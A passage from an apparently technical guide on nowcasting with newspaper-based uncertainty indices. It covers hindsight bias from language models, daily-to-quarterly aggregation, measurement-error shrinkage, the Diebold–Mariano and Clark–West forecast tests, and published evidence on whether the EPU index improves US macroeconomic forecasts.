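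### Models trained only on earlier text

The most thorough remedy for historical tests is to train a separate model for each date. *DatedGPT* (2026) introduces twelve models, with yearly training-data cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. A forecast test for 2019 would use the model whose data stops at the end of 2018. The models perform about as well as others of their size, but each has only 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), while Llama 3.3 has 70 billion.

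The examples that teach a model to follow instructions also need a cutoff. The *DatedGPT* models use a separate set of examples for each year. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) describes another family, in which the 1999 model learned both language and instructions from text available by 1999. Fine-tuning a model for an index requires the same caution. In one test, Hartley fine-tuned Longformer only on coders' labels for articles up to 2005, but the underlying model had already learned from text written well after 2005.

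A researcher who finds the small models too inaccurate can still use them to gauge the bias, by comparing their scores with those of an ordinary model. The ordinary model should be of similar size, such as Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, since a gap between a tiny dated model and a huge modern one could reflect ability instead. For an index, the useful months to compare are those just before well-known crises. If the ordinary model's scores are consistently gloomier in those months and the two models agree elsewhere, hindsight is the likely reason.

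Forecasts recorded before the outcome exists avoid the problem. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) sets up such a test for US economic indicators, storing each model's nowcast before the official release and comparing it with Federal Reserve nowcasts and the Bloomberg survey of economists. Testing this way is slow, because a year provides only four GDP figures.

### From daily text to monthly and quarterly data

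Articles appear daily and GDP appears quarterly, so the forecaster has to combine them. The simplest method is to average the daily index over each month or quarter. Averaging removes noise, and daily indices have plenty. In early September 2026, Baker, Bloom and Davis, in *Economic Policy Uncertainty Index for United States (USEPUINDXD)*, published these values:

| Friday 4 | Saturday 5 | Sunday 6 | Monday 7 (Labor Day) | Tuesday 8 |
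|---|---|---|---|---|
| 195 | 648 | 710 | 466 | 264 |

Policy uncertainty presumably did not triple overnight and then fall back after the holiday. If weekend values are regularly higher, even a monthly average depends on how many weekend days the month has. Suppose weekdays average 200 and weekend days 650. A 30-day month then averages 320 with eight weekend days and 350 with ten, a difference of 9 percent. Researchers can prevent this by subtracting the usual value for each day of the week, provided they estimate those values from earlier data.

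An average also gives the first day of a quarter the same weight as the last. Estimating a separate coefficient for each of 90 days would be hopeless with, say, 120 quarters of data. Mixed data sampling, usually called MIDAS, instead makes the daily weights follow a smooth curve:

$$y_q = \alpha + \gamma\sum_{j=0}^{89} w_j\, s_{q,j} + \varepsilon_q, \qquad w_j = \frac{e^{\theta_1 j+\theta_2 j^2}}{\sum_{k=0}^{89} e^{\theta_1 k+\theta_2 k^2}}$$

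Here $y_q$ is growth in quarter $q$, $s_{q,j}$ is the index $j$ days before the last available day, and the weights $w_j$ add up to 1. The parameters $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ determine all 90 weights. If both are zero, the formula gives a plain average. If $\theta_1$ is −0.05 and $\theta_2$ is zero, the latest 30 days receive 79 percent of the weight, compared with 33 percent in a plain average. The forecaster uses past quarters to estimate $\theta_1$, $\theta_2$, $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ together.

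With monthly indices there is less need for a curve, because the forecaster can simply include the quarter's three monthly values as separate covariates.

### Nowcasting before the quarter ends

On 15 February, a nowcaster has text for only the first 46 days of the quarter. The nowcaster should then estimate the equation using only the first 46 days of text from each past quarter. Estimating $\gamma$ from complete quarters and applying it to a partial one gives the text too much influence, because an average of fewer days is noisier. If each day's value has an independent random error of 30 points, the typical error is about 3 points for a 90-day average and about 8 points for a 15-day average.

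A separate equation for each stage of the quarter is easy to understand but wasteful, since every equation starts from scratch. Dynamic factor models such as Thorsrud's use one set of equations throughout. They are usually updated with a Kalman filter, a procedure that revises the estimate whenever a number arrives:

$$\text{new estimate} = \text{old estimate} + K \times (\text{observed value} - \text{expected value})$$

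The factor $K$ is small for a noisy series and larger for a reliable one. If $K$ is 0.01 and the news index is 30 points above the model's prediction, the estimate rises by 0.3. When a series has no new value, the model skips that update and carries its estimate forward. This suits real data, where the latest value in one series may be from yesterday and the latest in another from three months ago.

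### A checklist for 31 March 2026

Suppose a forecaster nowcasts US GDP growth for January to March 2026 at midday on Tuesday 31 March, about a month before the first official estimate.

1. **GDP.** Use growth for the fourth quarter of 2025 and earlier as published by that morning. When repeating the exercise later, take that day's vintage and leave out subsequent revisions.
2. **Headline EPU index.** Use the values Baker and colleagues had online: 253.7 for January, 255.4 for February and 260.1 for March. They average 256.4. The figures online on 6 May average 266.7, and nobody had them yet.
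3. **Category indices.** The overall category series of Baker and colleagues stops at 345.2 for February. Leave March blank or predict it from earlier data.
4. **Global EPU index.** The latest month is November 2025, so this index contains nothing about the quarter.
5. **Daily text.** Stop at 30 March, the 89th day of the quarter, and use only the first 89 days of each past quarter when estimating the equation.
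6. **Beige Book.** Use the issue of 4 March, and date its contents to the weeks before late February. The next one is due on 15 April.
7. **Minutes.** Use those of the January meeting. The minutes of the meeting on 17 and 18 March will appear on 8 April.
8. **Staff forecasts.** The latest public ones are from 2020, so they can help estimate past relationships but offer no view of this quarter.
9. **Index construction.** Fix the keywords, thresholds, topics and base period with data up to 30 March. For each past forecast in the test, repeat those choices with data up to that forecast's own date.
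10. **Language model.** Record the exact version and prompt. For past forecasts, use a model whose training ended before each date, or report how much the results change when such a model replaces the modern one.
11. **Storage.** Save the article counts, scores, input data and forecast with the time, before the official figure comes out.

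## Testing whether a noisy index improves a forecast

A forecaster who has dated an index correctly can test whether it would have improved past forecasts. But much of an index's monthly movement is unrelated to what the index is meant to measure, and this noise affects both the forecasts and the test.

### Where the noise comes from

Some of the noise comes from the choice of newspapers, disagreements between coders and classification errors. Some also comes from chance variation in how many qualifying articles a newspaper prints each month, which is the easiest source to measure. If a newspaper prints 3,000 articles a month and 0.25 percent qualify, which is close to the average for the EPU rule, the expected count is 7.5. If articles qualify independently, chance alone typically moves the count by about 37 percent (one divided by the square root of the expected count). Ten such newspapers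 together have an expected count of 75 and a typical error of about 12 percent.

The real error is larger because one budget dispute can produce several articles. If qualifying articles always came in threes, 7.5 articles would cover only 2.5 stories, and chance would move the count by 63 percent.

Chance could explain much of why the New York Times index of Keith and colleagues has a correlation of only 0.68 with the official ten-paper index. If real coverage swings by $v$ percent around its average and chance adds $c$ percent for a single paper, the expected correlation between one paper and an average of ten that includes it is

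$$r = \sqrt{\frac{v^2 + c^2/10}{v^2 + c^2}}$$

If $v$ is 30, which is a guess, and $c$ is 37, the correlation is 0.68. But the Times printed about 7,300 articles a month in those years, so its $c$ should be closer to 23 and the correlation about 0.8. The remaining difference probably comes from the newspaper's choice of stories.

### How noise shrinks a coefficient

Write the index as the construct plus noise, $s_t = u^*_t + n_t$, and suppose that one unit more of the construct raises the outcome by $\gamma$. If the noise is unrelated to everything else, a regression of the outcome on the index gives, in a large sample,

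$$\hat\gamma \approx \lambda\gamma, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\text{Var}(u^*)}{\text{Var}(u^*)+\text{Var}(n)}$$

The factor $\lambda$ equals the squared correlation between the index and the construct. If the correlation is 0.7, $\lambda$ is 0.49, so the estimated coefficient is about half its true size and the index explains about half as much of the outcome's variation as the construct would.

Battaglia, Christensen and colleagues (2024), in *Inference for Regression with Variables Generated by AI or Machine Learning*, apply this reasoning to a model based on the EPU index. They treat the monthly count as a random draw in which each of $C$ articles qualifies with probability $\theta$, the true rate of policy uncertainty. Then

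$$\lambda = \frac{\text{Var}(\theta)}{\text{Var}(\theta) + E[1/C]\,E[\theta(1-\theta)]}$$

If $\theta$ averages 0.25 percent and has a standard deviation of 0.075 percentage points, $\lambda$ is 0.40 for one newspaper with 3,000 articles a month and 0.87 for ten such newspapers.

Battaglia and colleagues show that when a regression uses a generated variable, the usual confidence interval has about the right width but the wrong centre. Researchers usually worry about the standard errors, which determine the width. If the true effect is four standard errors from zero and the estimate is shrunk by 13 percent, the interval moves by about half a standard error, and a 95 percent interval contains the true value about 92 percent of the time. With four times as many months, the standard error halves, so the shift grows to about one standard error and the interval contains the true value about 82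 percent of the time. A longer sample therefore makes the problem worse unless each month also has more articles.

Other covariates add to the shrinkage. If they explain a share $R^2$ of the index's variation, the factor becomes $(\lambda - R^2)/(1 - R^2)$. With a $\lambda$ of 0.49 and an $R^2$ of 0.25, the factor is 0.32. Some of the lost effect shows up in the coefficients on the other covariates, so a study could attribute an effect of policy uncertainty to share price volatility because volatility is easier to measure.

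### Why a forecaster should keep the shrunken coefficient

For a study of causes, the shrunken coefficient is a wrong answer. A forecaster, however, observes only the noisy index and needs the coefficient that works best with it, which is the shrunken one. Suppose the construct has a variance of 1, $\gamma$ is 1, and the index has a correlation of 0.7 with the construct:

| Coefficient on the index | Squared error left by not knowing the construct |
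|---|---|
| 0 (no index) | 1.00 |
| 0.49 (ordinary regression) | 0.51 |
| 1 (corrected for noise) | 1.04 |

With the corrected coefficient, the forecast reacts to noise as strongly as to real uncertainty, and the forecaster would do slightly better without the index.

This argument fails if the noise changes. Suppose a forecaster estimates the coefficient at 0.87 from ten newspapers, and then nine of them leave the archive. The right coefficient is now 0.40, and keeping 0.87 leaves a squared error of 1.14, again worse than having no index. If the noise falls instead, the old coefficient does less harm, because a coefficient that is too small only wastes information. A new language model or a change in journalists' vocabulary can have similar effects, so forecasters should check whether the index has become more or less volatile before relying on an old coefficient.

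### What the corrections can repair

Researchers studying causes can often remove the shrinkage. *Achieving Reliable Causal Inference with Data-Mined Variables* (2020) points out that machine-generated variables have an advantage over many other badly measured ones, because labelled data show how large the error is. Battaglia and colleagues propose two methods:

- They calculate the bias and subtract it. When each observation is a document with a yes-or-no label, this requires an estimate of the false positive rate from a sample labelled by people. The sample can be much smaller than the full data set, whereas earlier methods based on instrumental variables assume that the two are of similar size.
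- They estimate the construct and the regression together, in one statistical model. This takes far more computation, but it also works where no formula for the bias is available.

The bias can be large even when the classifier is accurate. Battaglia and colleagues used a language model's labels of whether job advertisements offered remote work, which were highly accurate, and related them to the wages offered in each occupation. Most of the uncorrected estimates fell outside the corrected confidence intervals.

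Battaglia and colleagues also suggest that their methods could improve forecasting models that use sentiment indices. Correcting only the coefficient would make the forecasts worse, as the table shows. Joint estimation is more promising because it can estimate the construct better, for example by giving less weight to months with few articles. But the joint model also uses the outcomes to estimate the construct, so a forecaster has to re-estimate the model at each past date with only the outcomes known by then.

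The corrections depend on assumptions about the noise. In the EPU example, Battaglia and colleagues assume that the article count is unrelated to the outcome once the true rate of uncertainty is known, which they call credible. This assumption would fail if journalists used the word "uncertainty" more freely whenever share prices fell. A correction based on coders' labels also cannot recover relevant articles of a kind that coders never read. Hartley adds that such methods do not necessarily help when a new classifier or threshold changes the kind of articles an index counts.

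### The cost of one more coefficient

Even a noiseless index adds some error to a forecast, because the forecaster has to estimate its coefficient from limited data. If the benchmark's errors have variance $\sigma^2$ and the forecaster has $T$ observations, each extra coefficient adds about $\sigma^2/T$ to the mean squared forecast error. That is 1 percent of $\sigma^2$ with 100 observations and 2.5 percent with 40 quarters. Adding all 11 EPU category indices to a model with 100 observations would add about 11 percent.

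To improve a forecast based on 100 observations, an index therefore has to explain more than 1 percent of what the benchmark leaves unexplained. Suppose true policy uncertainty explains 1.5 percent. An index that has a correlation of 0.7 with it explains about half of that, or 0.74 percent, and adding the index makes forecasts about a quarter of a percent worse. With 200 observations, the threshold falls to 0.5 percent and the same index improves forecasts.

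Clark and McCracken (2009), in *In-Sample Tests of Predictive Ability*, turned this into a stricter test for a single new predictor. The usual test of whether the coefficient differs from zero requires a squared t-statistic above 2.706 at the 10 percent level. Showing that the predictor is strong enough to improve a forecast requires a value above 5.217, which raises the cutoff for the t-statistic itself from about 1.6 to about 2.3.

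A forecaster who can't tell whether a weak index is worth its cost can average the forecasts made with and without it. Clark and McCracken (2008), in *Combining Forecasts From Nested Models*, derived the best weights. For a single extra variable, the weight on the benchmark is roughly

$$\frac{1}{1+t^2}$$

where $t$ is the t-statistic of the index's coefficient. If $t$ is 1, each forecast gets half the weight, and if $t$ is 2, the benchmark gets a fifth. Clark and McCracken found the gains often small but very consistent, and simple equal averages did about as well as more complicated ones.

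### Setting up the comparison

1. Choose a strong benchmark. It should contain past values of the outcome, financial variables such as credit spreads, and business or consumer surveys. Rogers and Xu used a demanding one, with four past values of the outcome and several common factors from a large set of economic and financial series. They also ran the uncertainty indices against two financial rivals, one of which was the part of corporate borrowing costs that default risk doesn't explain.
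2. Divide the sample. Rogers and Xu estimated their first models on 1990 to 1999 and forecast the period from 2000 to mid-2018. More forecasts give the test more evidence, but then the early ones have to rely on less data. In a survey of these methods, Clark and McCracken (2010), in *Testing for Unconditional Predictive Ability*, found no theory of the best division and saw studies with anything from 0.05 to 10 forecasts per initial observation.
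3. Forecast recursively. After each period, add the new data and re-estimate everything, including the factors and the number of past values. A rolling version also drops the oldest observation each time, which lets the coefficient adapt if the noise changes but leaves less data for estimating it.
4. Store both forecasts and the outcome for each period, using a vintage of the outcome chosen in advance.
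5. Calculate both mean squared forecast errors and their ratio, then test whether the difference could be luck.

### The Diebold–Mariano test

Let $e_1$ be the benchmark's forecast error and $e_2$ the error of the model with the index. The Diebold–Mariano test uses the difference between the squared errors in each period:

$$d_t = e_{1t}^2 - e_{2t}^2, \qquad DM = \frac{\bar d}{\text{standard error of } \bar d}$$

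A clearly positive value means that the forecasts with the index were more accurate on average.

When forecasts look several periods ahead, their errors overlap. Forecasts of growth over the next year made in March and in June share nine months, so one surprise affects both. The test's standard error has to allow for this. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, found that the usual variance estimate is frequently negative in samples of realistic size, which makes the test statistic impossible to calculate. Some other estimators guarantee a positive value.

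In *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, Diebold (2015) complained that economists were using the Diebold-Mariano test to choose between models, when he and Roberto Mariano had intended it for comparing forecasts, such as those of two survey panels. He argues that simpler and more convincing methods for choosing between models use the full sample. The best reason to run out-of-sample tests anyway seems to be the one given in Clark and McCracken's 2010 survey, that they can reveal that a variable's predictive power has changed over time.

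### The Clark–West test

The models in a text-index test are nested, meaning the larger one becomes the benchmark if the index's coefficient is zero. If the index is useless, the larger model still has to estimate that coefficient and will rarely get exactly zero, so its forecasts should be slightly worse and the average of $d_t$ should be negative. The Diebold–Mariano test assumes a useless index would give an average of zero, so it will miss many useful indices.

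Clark and West (2006), in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models*, correct for this by subtracting the squared gap between the two forecasts from the larger model's squared error:

$$f_t = e_{1t}^2 - \left[e_{2t}^2 - (\hat y_{1t} - \hat y_{2t})^2\right]$$

The forecaster averages $f_t$ and divides the average by its standard error. A result above 1.282 is evidence for the index at the 10 percent level, and one above 1.645 is evidence at the 5 percent level. In 48 sets of simulations with a useless extra variable and a 10 percent cutoff, the median false alarm rate was 8 percent for this test and 0.8 percent for the unadjusted comparison.

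A little algebra shows what the test measures, since $f_t$ can also be written as

$$f_t = 2\,e_{1t}\,(\hat y_{2t} - \hat y_{1t})$$

$f_t$ is positive whenever the index moves the forecast from the benchmark toward the actual value, even if it overshoots by a lot. Suppose growth is 3 percent and the benchmark forecast is 2 percent. If the larger model forecasts 5 percent, its error is twice as large as the benchmark's, but $f_t$ is still +6.

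The test can therefore favour a variable that did not reduce the error. Clark and West forecast US GDP growth one quarter ahead for 1985 to 2004, first from its previous value alone and then from that value and an index of national economic activity. In their rolling version, adding the index raised the mean squared error from 3.89 to 3.93. But the squared gap between the two forecasts averaged about 1, so the test favoured the index, with a t-statistic of 2.07.

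Clark and McCracken's 2010 survey explains the disagreement by distinguishing two kinds of accuracy. The Clark–West test concerns accuracy in the population, or whether the variable would help a forecaster who knew the true coefficients. A forecaster who has to estimate them needs to know about accuracy in finite samples. Raffaella Giacomini and Halbert White showed in 2006 that the Diebold–Mariano statistic can test this if the forecaster estimates the models on a short rolling window and makes many forecasts. For recursive forecasts, Clark and McCracken offer a simulation method that works in some common cases.

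If an index passes the Clark–West test but doesn't reduce the forecast error, the model is probably giving too much weight to a real signal. The obvious response is to average the model's forecast with the benchmark forecast. The mean squared error of an equal average is the mean of the two forecasts' mean squared errors minus a quarter of the average squared gap between the forecasts. In the GDP example, that is about 3.65, or 6 percent below the benchmark's error.

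Failing the test is weak evidence that an index is useless. In one simulation resembling monthly share returns, the extra variable reduced the error by about 5 percent if the coefficients were known. With 360 forecasts, the Clark–West test detected this improvement only 19 percent of the time, and the unadjusted comparison detected it 3 percent of the time. Detection rates were much higher in simulations resembling quarterly GDP growth, usually above 80 percent, but the extra variable in those simulations was a far stronger predictor than most text indices are likely to be.

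Statisticians are still improving these tests. In *A Novel Approach to Predictive Accuracy Testing in Nested Environments*, Pitarakis proposes one that compares the squared errors of nested models directly and still allows standard critical values. In *Predictive Ability Tests with Possibly Overlapping Models*, Corradi, Fosten and Gutknecht (2024) cover models that share some covariates. Their test would suit comparing two models that use the same financial variables, where one adds the EPU index and the other adds a news sentiment index.

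### Bad quarters and recessions

An index may do little for the average forecast and still warn of bad outcomes. To test this, the forecaster predicts a low quantile of growth, such as the value $q$ that growth should fall below only 10 percent of the time. Rogers and Xu estimated such quantiles of GDP growth up to eight quarters ahead. For a quantile $\tau$, the loss is

$$L = \begin{cases} \tau\,(y-q) & \text{if } y \ge q\\ (1-\tau)\,(q-y) & \text{if } y < q\end{cases}$$

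Suppose the benchmark puts the 10 percent quantile at −1 and the model with the index puts it at −2. If growth turns out to be −4, the losses are 2.7 and 1.8, so the index reduces the loss by 0.9. If growth is 2, the losses are 0.3 and 0.4, so the index increases the loss by 0.1. The lower forecast is therefore better only if very bad quarters make up more than a tenth of the total, which prevents a model from scoring well simply by always predicting low growth.

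Averaging the losses and testing the difference works as before, but there is much less evidence. In 80 quarters, only about eight outcomes should fall below a correct 10 percent quantile forecast, and they may all come from two recessions.

A common measure for recession probabilities is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a recession and 0 otherwise. If 10 percent of quarters are in recession, always forecasting 10 percent gives a score of 0.09. A model that gives 50 percent in every recession quarter and 6 percent in every other quarter does better, with a score of 0.028. The share of correct yes-or-no calls is a poor measure because someone who never predicts a recession is right 90 percent of the time.

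The benchmark for this test should include the gap between long and short interest rates, a well-known recession predictor. Months within the same recession are not independent evidence, and the United States had only four recessions between 1985 and 2020. A useful check is to leave out each recession in turn, estimate the model on the others, and see whether the index would have helped forecast the omitted one.

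### Searching, crises and placebos

A researcher who tests 20 useless, unrelated indices at the 10 percent level has an 88 percent chance of finding at least one that passes. Variations on one index also count as tests, so three thresholds, two ways of adding up scores and three choices of past values make 18 tests. Testing out of sample does not prevent this, since the researcher can repeat the test with other indices or versions until one passes.

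Some tests allow for the search by estimating how good the best of many forecasts would look by luck. Clark and McCracken warn in their 2010 survey that the best-known of these tests, by White and by Peter Hansen, suit models that are not nested. For a small set of models that all nest the benchmark, Kirstin Hubrich and Kenneth West compare the largest adjusted t-statistic with the largest of a set of simulated random values. With 20 unrelated indices, this raises the 10 percent cutoff from 1.28 to about 2.56.

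Searching over outcomes has the same effect. Rogers and Xu tested each uncertainty measure on 128 economic series at the 10 percent level. The Clark–West test's actual false alarm rate is 5 to 10 percent, so a useless measure would pass for about 6 to 13 series on average. Many of the series move together, so the number could easily be higher by luck.

A single crisis can also decide the result. Suppose that in 79 of 80 quarters the benchmark's squared error is 4 and adding the index raises it to 4.1. In the remaining quarter, the second of 2020, the benchmark misses by 30 points and the model with the index misses by 28. The index then cuts the mean squared error over all 80 quarters by 9 percent, even though it made the forecast worse in 79 of them.

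A plot of the running total of $d_t$ shows this. If the index is useful, the line should climb through much of the sample, but in this example it drifts down and then jumps once. Forecasters should report results with and without 2008–09 and 2020, as Rogers and Xu partly did by splitting their sample at 2008. An index that helps only in crises may still be worth having, but one or two crises are too few to establish that it will help in the next one.

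A placebo index is a good check on the whole procedure. The researcher builds it the same way as the real index, but from words that should have nothing to do with the outcome, such as "orchestra", "bicycle" or "Tuesday", and runs it through the same tests. Building 200 placebos shows how large a gain the corpus and method can produce by chance. If 30 of them do at least as well as the real index, the real index's result is unremarkable.

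The placebo words should match about as many articles as the real rule does and produce a series that is about as persistent from month to month. Random numbers are too easy to beat because they lack the slow drifts caused by changes in the archive. The words should also be unrelated to what is being forecast. Mentions of "restaurant", for example, might fall in a recession because people eat out less, which would make the word a real predictor.

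A closer placebo keeps the economy and policy search terms but drops the uncertainty terms. If it forecasts as well as the EPU index, the gain comes from news about economic policy in general. A forecaster could still use the index, but the result would undermine the claim that uncertainty itself predicts the outcome.

### From forecasts to a verdict

Here are eight invented quarters of GDP growth, with forecasts one quarter ahead:

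| Quarter | Growth | Benchmark | With index | Benchmark error² | Index model error² | Gap between forecasts² | $f_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 | −2 |
| 6 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 7 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 8 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
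| Average | | | | 1.125 | 1.25 | 2.375 | 2.25 |

Adding the index raised the mean squared error from 1.125 to 1.25, a ratio of 1.11. The average of $d_t$ is −0.125 and its standard error is 0.875, so the Diebold–Mariano statistic is −0.14. These results give no evidence that the index made the forecasts more accurate.

The average of $f_t$ is 2.25 with a standard error of 1.10, so the Clark–West statistic is 2.05, above the 5 percent cutoff. The index moved the forecast in the right direction in five of the eight quarters and in the wrong direction only in quarter 5. But it overshot in quarters 3 and 6, and in quarter 7 it moved a forecast that was already correct.

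Quarter 4, the only one in which output shrank, contributes most to this result. Without it, the Clark–West statistic falls to 1.70, still just above the cutoff, but the model with the index has twice the benchmark's error. Averaging the two forecasts equally gives a mean squared error of 0.59 over all eight quarters, about half the benchmark's. Without quarter 4, the average's error is still 25% lower than the benchmark's.

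Eight forecasts are far too few for a real test, but if the same pattern held over 80 quarters, the forecaster should not switch to the model with the index. If few placebos did as well, the forecaster should start recording the equal average alongside the benchmark, and adopt it only if it also does better in quarters not used to choose it.

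## How well uncertainty and risk indices have forecast

Baker and colleagues produced the best-known estimates of what follows a rise in the EPU index. In their model of the US economy, an unexpected rise of 90 points is followed by falls of up to 1.1 percent in industrial production, 0.35 percent in employment and about 6 percent in investment. The index's average rose by that much between 2005–2006, before the financial crisis, and 2011–2012, a period of bitter fights over taxes and spending.

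The model is a vector autoregression (VAR), in which every variable depends on the recent past of all the variables:

$$y_t = c + A_1 y_{t-1} + A_2 y_{t-2} + A_3 y_{t-3} + e_t$$

Here $y_t$ holds five monthly series: the EPU index, share prices, the Federal Reserve's interest rate, employment and industrial production. (The investment figure comes from a similar quarterly model.) The surprises $e_t$ in different series often occur in the same month, as when the index jumps and share prices fall, so the researcher has to decide which variable to attribute them to. Baker and colleagues put the EPU index first, which attributes any shared surprise to policy uncertainty. Adding a survey of consumer sentiment shrank the peak effect on production by about a third when the EPU index was placed ahead of the survey, and by about half when the survey was placed first.

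Baker and colleagues didn't test how well the Economic Policy Uncertainty index forecasts. They estimated the coefficients once, on data from 1985 to 2014, so the estimated response to a rise in 2007 already reflects the crisis that followed. They also didn't compare forecast errors with and without the index.

Baker and colleagues allow for three interpretations of their estimates. Policy uncertainty may harm the economy directly, it may amplify bad news that started elsewhere, or the index may merely summarise information that the other variables lack. The index would be useful to a forecaster in any of these cases, provided it contains information that a better benchmark also lacks.

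### A test on 128 economic series

In the broadest test, Rogers and Xu examined whether each of seven uncertainty measures improved on their demanding benchmark in forecasts of 128 monthly US series, covering output, jobs, prices and financial variables.

The table gives the number of series for which each measure passed the Clark–West test at the 10 percent level, for forecasts made from 2000 to mid-2018. It leaves out the seventh measure, which is quarterly and based on professional forecasters' errors, and includes two financial measures for comparison.

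| Measure | Source | 1 month ahead | 3 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPU index | Newspapers | 35 | 44 | 45 |
| Monetary policy uncertainty | Newspapers | 26 | 14 | 25 |
| VIX | Share option prices | 38 | 29 | 28 |
| Car-buying uncertainty | Consumer survey | 34 | 44 | 49 |
| Macroeconomic uncertainty | Errors of a statistical model | 56 | 54 | 35 |
| Financial uncertainty | Errors of a statistical model | 34 | 43 | 20 |
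| Excess bond premium | Corporate bond prices | 48 | 45 | 50 |
| Financial conditions index | Over 100 financial series | 55 | 48 | 35 |

The EPU index passed for about a third of the series at the longer horizons, well above the 6 to 13 expected by chance from a useless measure. At 12 months it did better than macroeconomic uncertainty, the strongest competing measure at short horizons, but slightly worse than the share of consumers who cite an uncertain future as a reason not to buy a car.

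An index can pass the Clark–West test without reducing the forecast error, so 45 passes do not mean 45 more accurate forecasts. Rogers and Xu also don't report which series passed, so someone forecasting industrial production can't tell whether it was among the 45.

Rogers and Xu mention in a footnote that the narrower EPU indices for monetary policy, regulation, financial regulation and trade policy outperformed the overall index out of sample. They give no figures, and with 11 categories to try, a few should come out ahead by chance. Still, this is one of the few forecast tests of a trade policy index. There is less evidence for geopolitical risk indices. The AI-GPR index is linked with weekly share returns, but that doesn't show whether it can forecast output.

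### Adding corporate bond spreads

Rogers and Xu ran a harder test, which was whether the EPU index helps a forecaster who already watches the bond market. Using data from 1990 to mid-2018, they put one uncertainty measure at a time into an equation that also included the financial conditions index, interest rates and the excess bond premium. This premium is the part of companies' borrowing costs that their risk of default doesn't explain, and it tends to rise when lenders become nervous.

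The EPU index did not help predict employment, unemployment or manufacturing output, and none of its nine t-statistics was much above 1 in absolute value. In the quarterly equations, it had no clear link with GDP or with business investment in structures, whereas Baker and colleagues estimated a 6 percent fall in investment. It had a clear link with residential investment, but higher uncertainty went with more house-building, the opposite of the expected direction. Only macroeconomic uncertainty kept its predictive power throughout.

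Those results are also in-sample, so they are limited evidence against the index, just as the original VAR is limited evidence for it. They also depend heavily on the period. The monthly equations gave nearly the opposite result for 1985 to 2007, when the EPU index was significant and largely displaced both financial measures at horizons of one and three months. After 2008 the index lost most of that advantage.

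I would be inconsistent to treat either period as the true one.

 The relationship changed, and a forecaster can't know in advance which version will hold next.

### Rebuilding the rivals

The macroeconomic uncertainty index looks like a strong predictor partly because of hindsight. It is based on the forecast errors of a large statistical model, estimated on the full sample with revised data. Rogers and Xu recalculated the index from each monthly vintage of the data since August 1999, keeping only the latest value each time. The published series peaks nearly 80 percent above its January 2000 level, while the recalculated series peaks about 40 percent above. Between 2000 and 2008, the published series rose and the recalculated series fell.

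They then repeated the out-of-sample test in two ways. One version forecast the revised outcomes from 2008 on. The other forecast the outcomes as first published, from September 2009 on, for the 105 series with suitable records. Each cell gives the number of passes at 1, 3 and 12 months:

| Measure | Revised outcomes (128 series) | First-published outcomes (105 series) |
|---|---|---|
| EPU index | 35, 21, 35 | 15, 25, 46 |
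| Macroeconomic uncertainty, published | 51, 56, 37 | 46, 52, 55 |
| Macroeconomic uncertainty, rebuilt | 27, 41, 25 | 41, 44, 44 |
| Financial uncertainty, published | 41, 60, 50 | 40, 48, 59 |
| Financial uncertainty, rebuilt | 30, 32, 45 | 26, 31, 46 |
| Excess bond premium | 46, 41, 48 | 40, 52, 58 |

On revised outcomes, the rebuilt macroeconomic uncertainty measure no longer leads the EPU index at 1 and 12 months. This fits the conclusion that Xu and Rogers reached in the journal version. The EPU index compares less well in the right-hand column, where the rebuilt measure stays well ahead at 1 and 3 months and the two are level only at 12. That test also begins after the 2008–09 recession and stops in 2018, so it contains no US recession.

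Rogers and Xu found that the EPU index was much more strongly related to the risk of low GDP growth when they used growth as first published instead of revised growth. The index's coefficient for the 10 percent quantile of next quarter's growth was −0.99 with first-published data and −0.21, indistinguishable from zero, with revised data. Perhaps journalists and statisticians work from the same early reports, and later revisions add information that neither had. If so, the index is more useful to a trader betting on the next official release than to a central bank assessing the actual state of the economy. Both estimates are in-sample, though, and they cover slightly different years.

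### Bad outcomes and recessions

Uncertainty measures seem to be better at describing how bad things could get than at improving the average forecast. In *Does Economic Uncertainty Predict Real Activity in Real-time?*, Keijsers and van Dijk (2022) tested 15 of them using only data available at each date. They forecast an index of current US economic activity and its four components: industrial production, employment, personal income, and manufacturing and trade sales. The measures helped predict the low quantiles, or left tail.

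Each measure is a noisy proxy for the same unobserved quantity, so Keijsers and van Dijk also combined them. Two factors captured much of what the 15 measures have in common. One reflects general uncertainty, with a slight emphasis on financial conditions. The other reflects consumer and media confidence and stays high after recessions end. Models with these factors improved forecasts more consistently than models with any single measure, which is a reason not to rely on the EPU index alone.

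The financial conditions index again performed well. In the working paper, it often forecast better than the factors, though the two were comparable for employment. The journal version, *Does economic uncertainty predict real activity in real time?* (2025), finds that the factors forecast employment better. Both versions find that the factors contain some information that the financial index lacks.

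Reif (2020), in *Macroeconomic uncertainty and forecasting macroeconomic aggregates*, tested a measure of uncertainty that doesn't use text. Reif added the measure, recalculated at each date, to a VAR with 11 US series and made 50 forecasts at each horizon. It barely helped in an ordinary linear model. Reif then let all the coefficients, and the size of the typical surprise, switch when uncertainty crossed a threshold. This usually made the central forecasts worse, with exceptions such as unemployment, but it improved the forecast ranges, especially when uncertainty was high. A forecaster might use an uncertainty index to widen the range around a GDP forecast without changing the central forecast, though the EPU index may not do this as well as Reif's measure.

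Recession forecasts are a natural use for a measure that helps mainly in the tail. Hathhorn, Jackson and Owyang (2026), in *Does Uncertainty Really Predict Recessions?*, found that uncertainty measures improved real-time recession forecasts beyond a set of financial variables, and that adding GDP growth helped further. For some measures, it also helped to ask whether uncertainty had exceeded its maximum over the past year. In its simplest form, the rule is

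$$m_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } u_t > \max(u_{t-1},\dots,u_{t-12})\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

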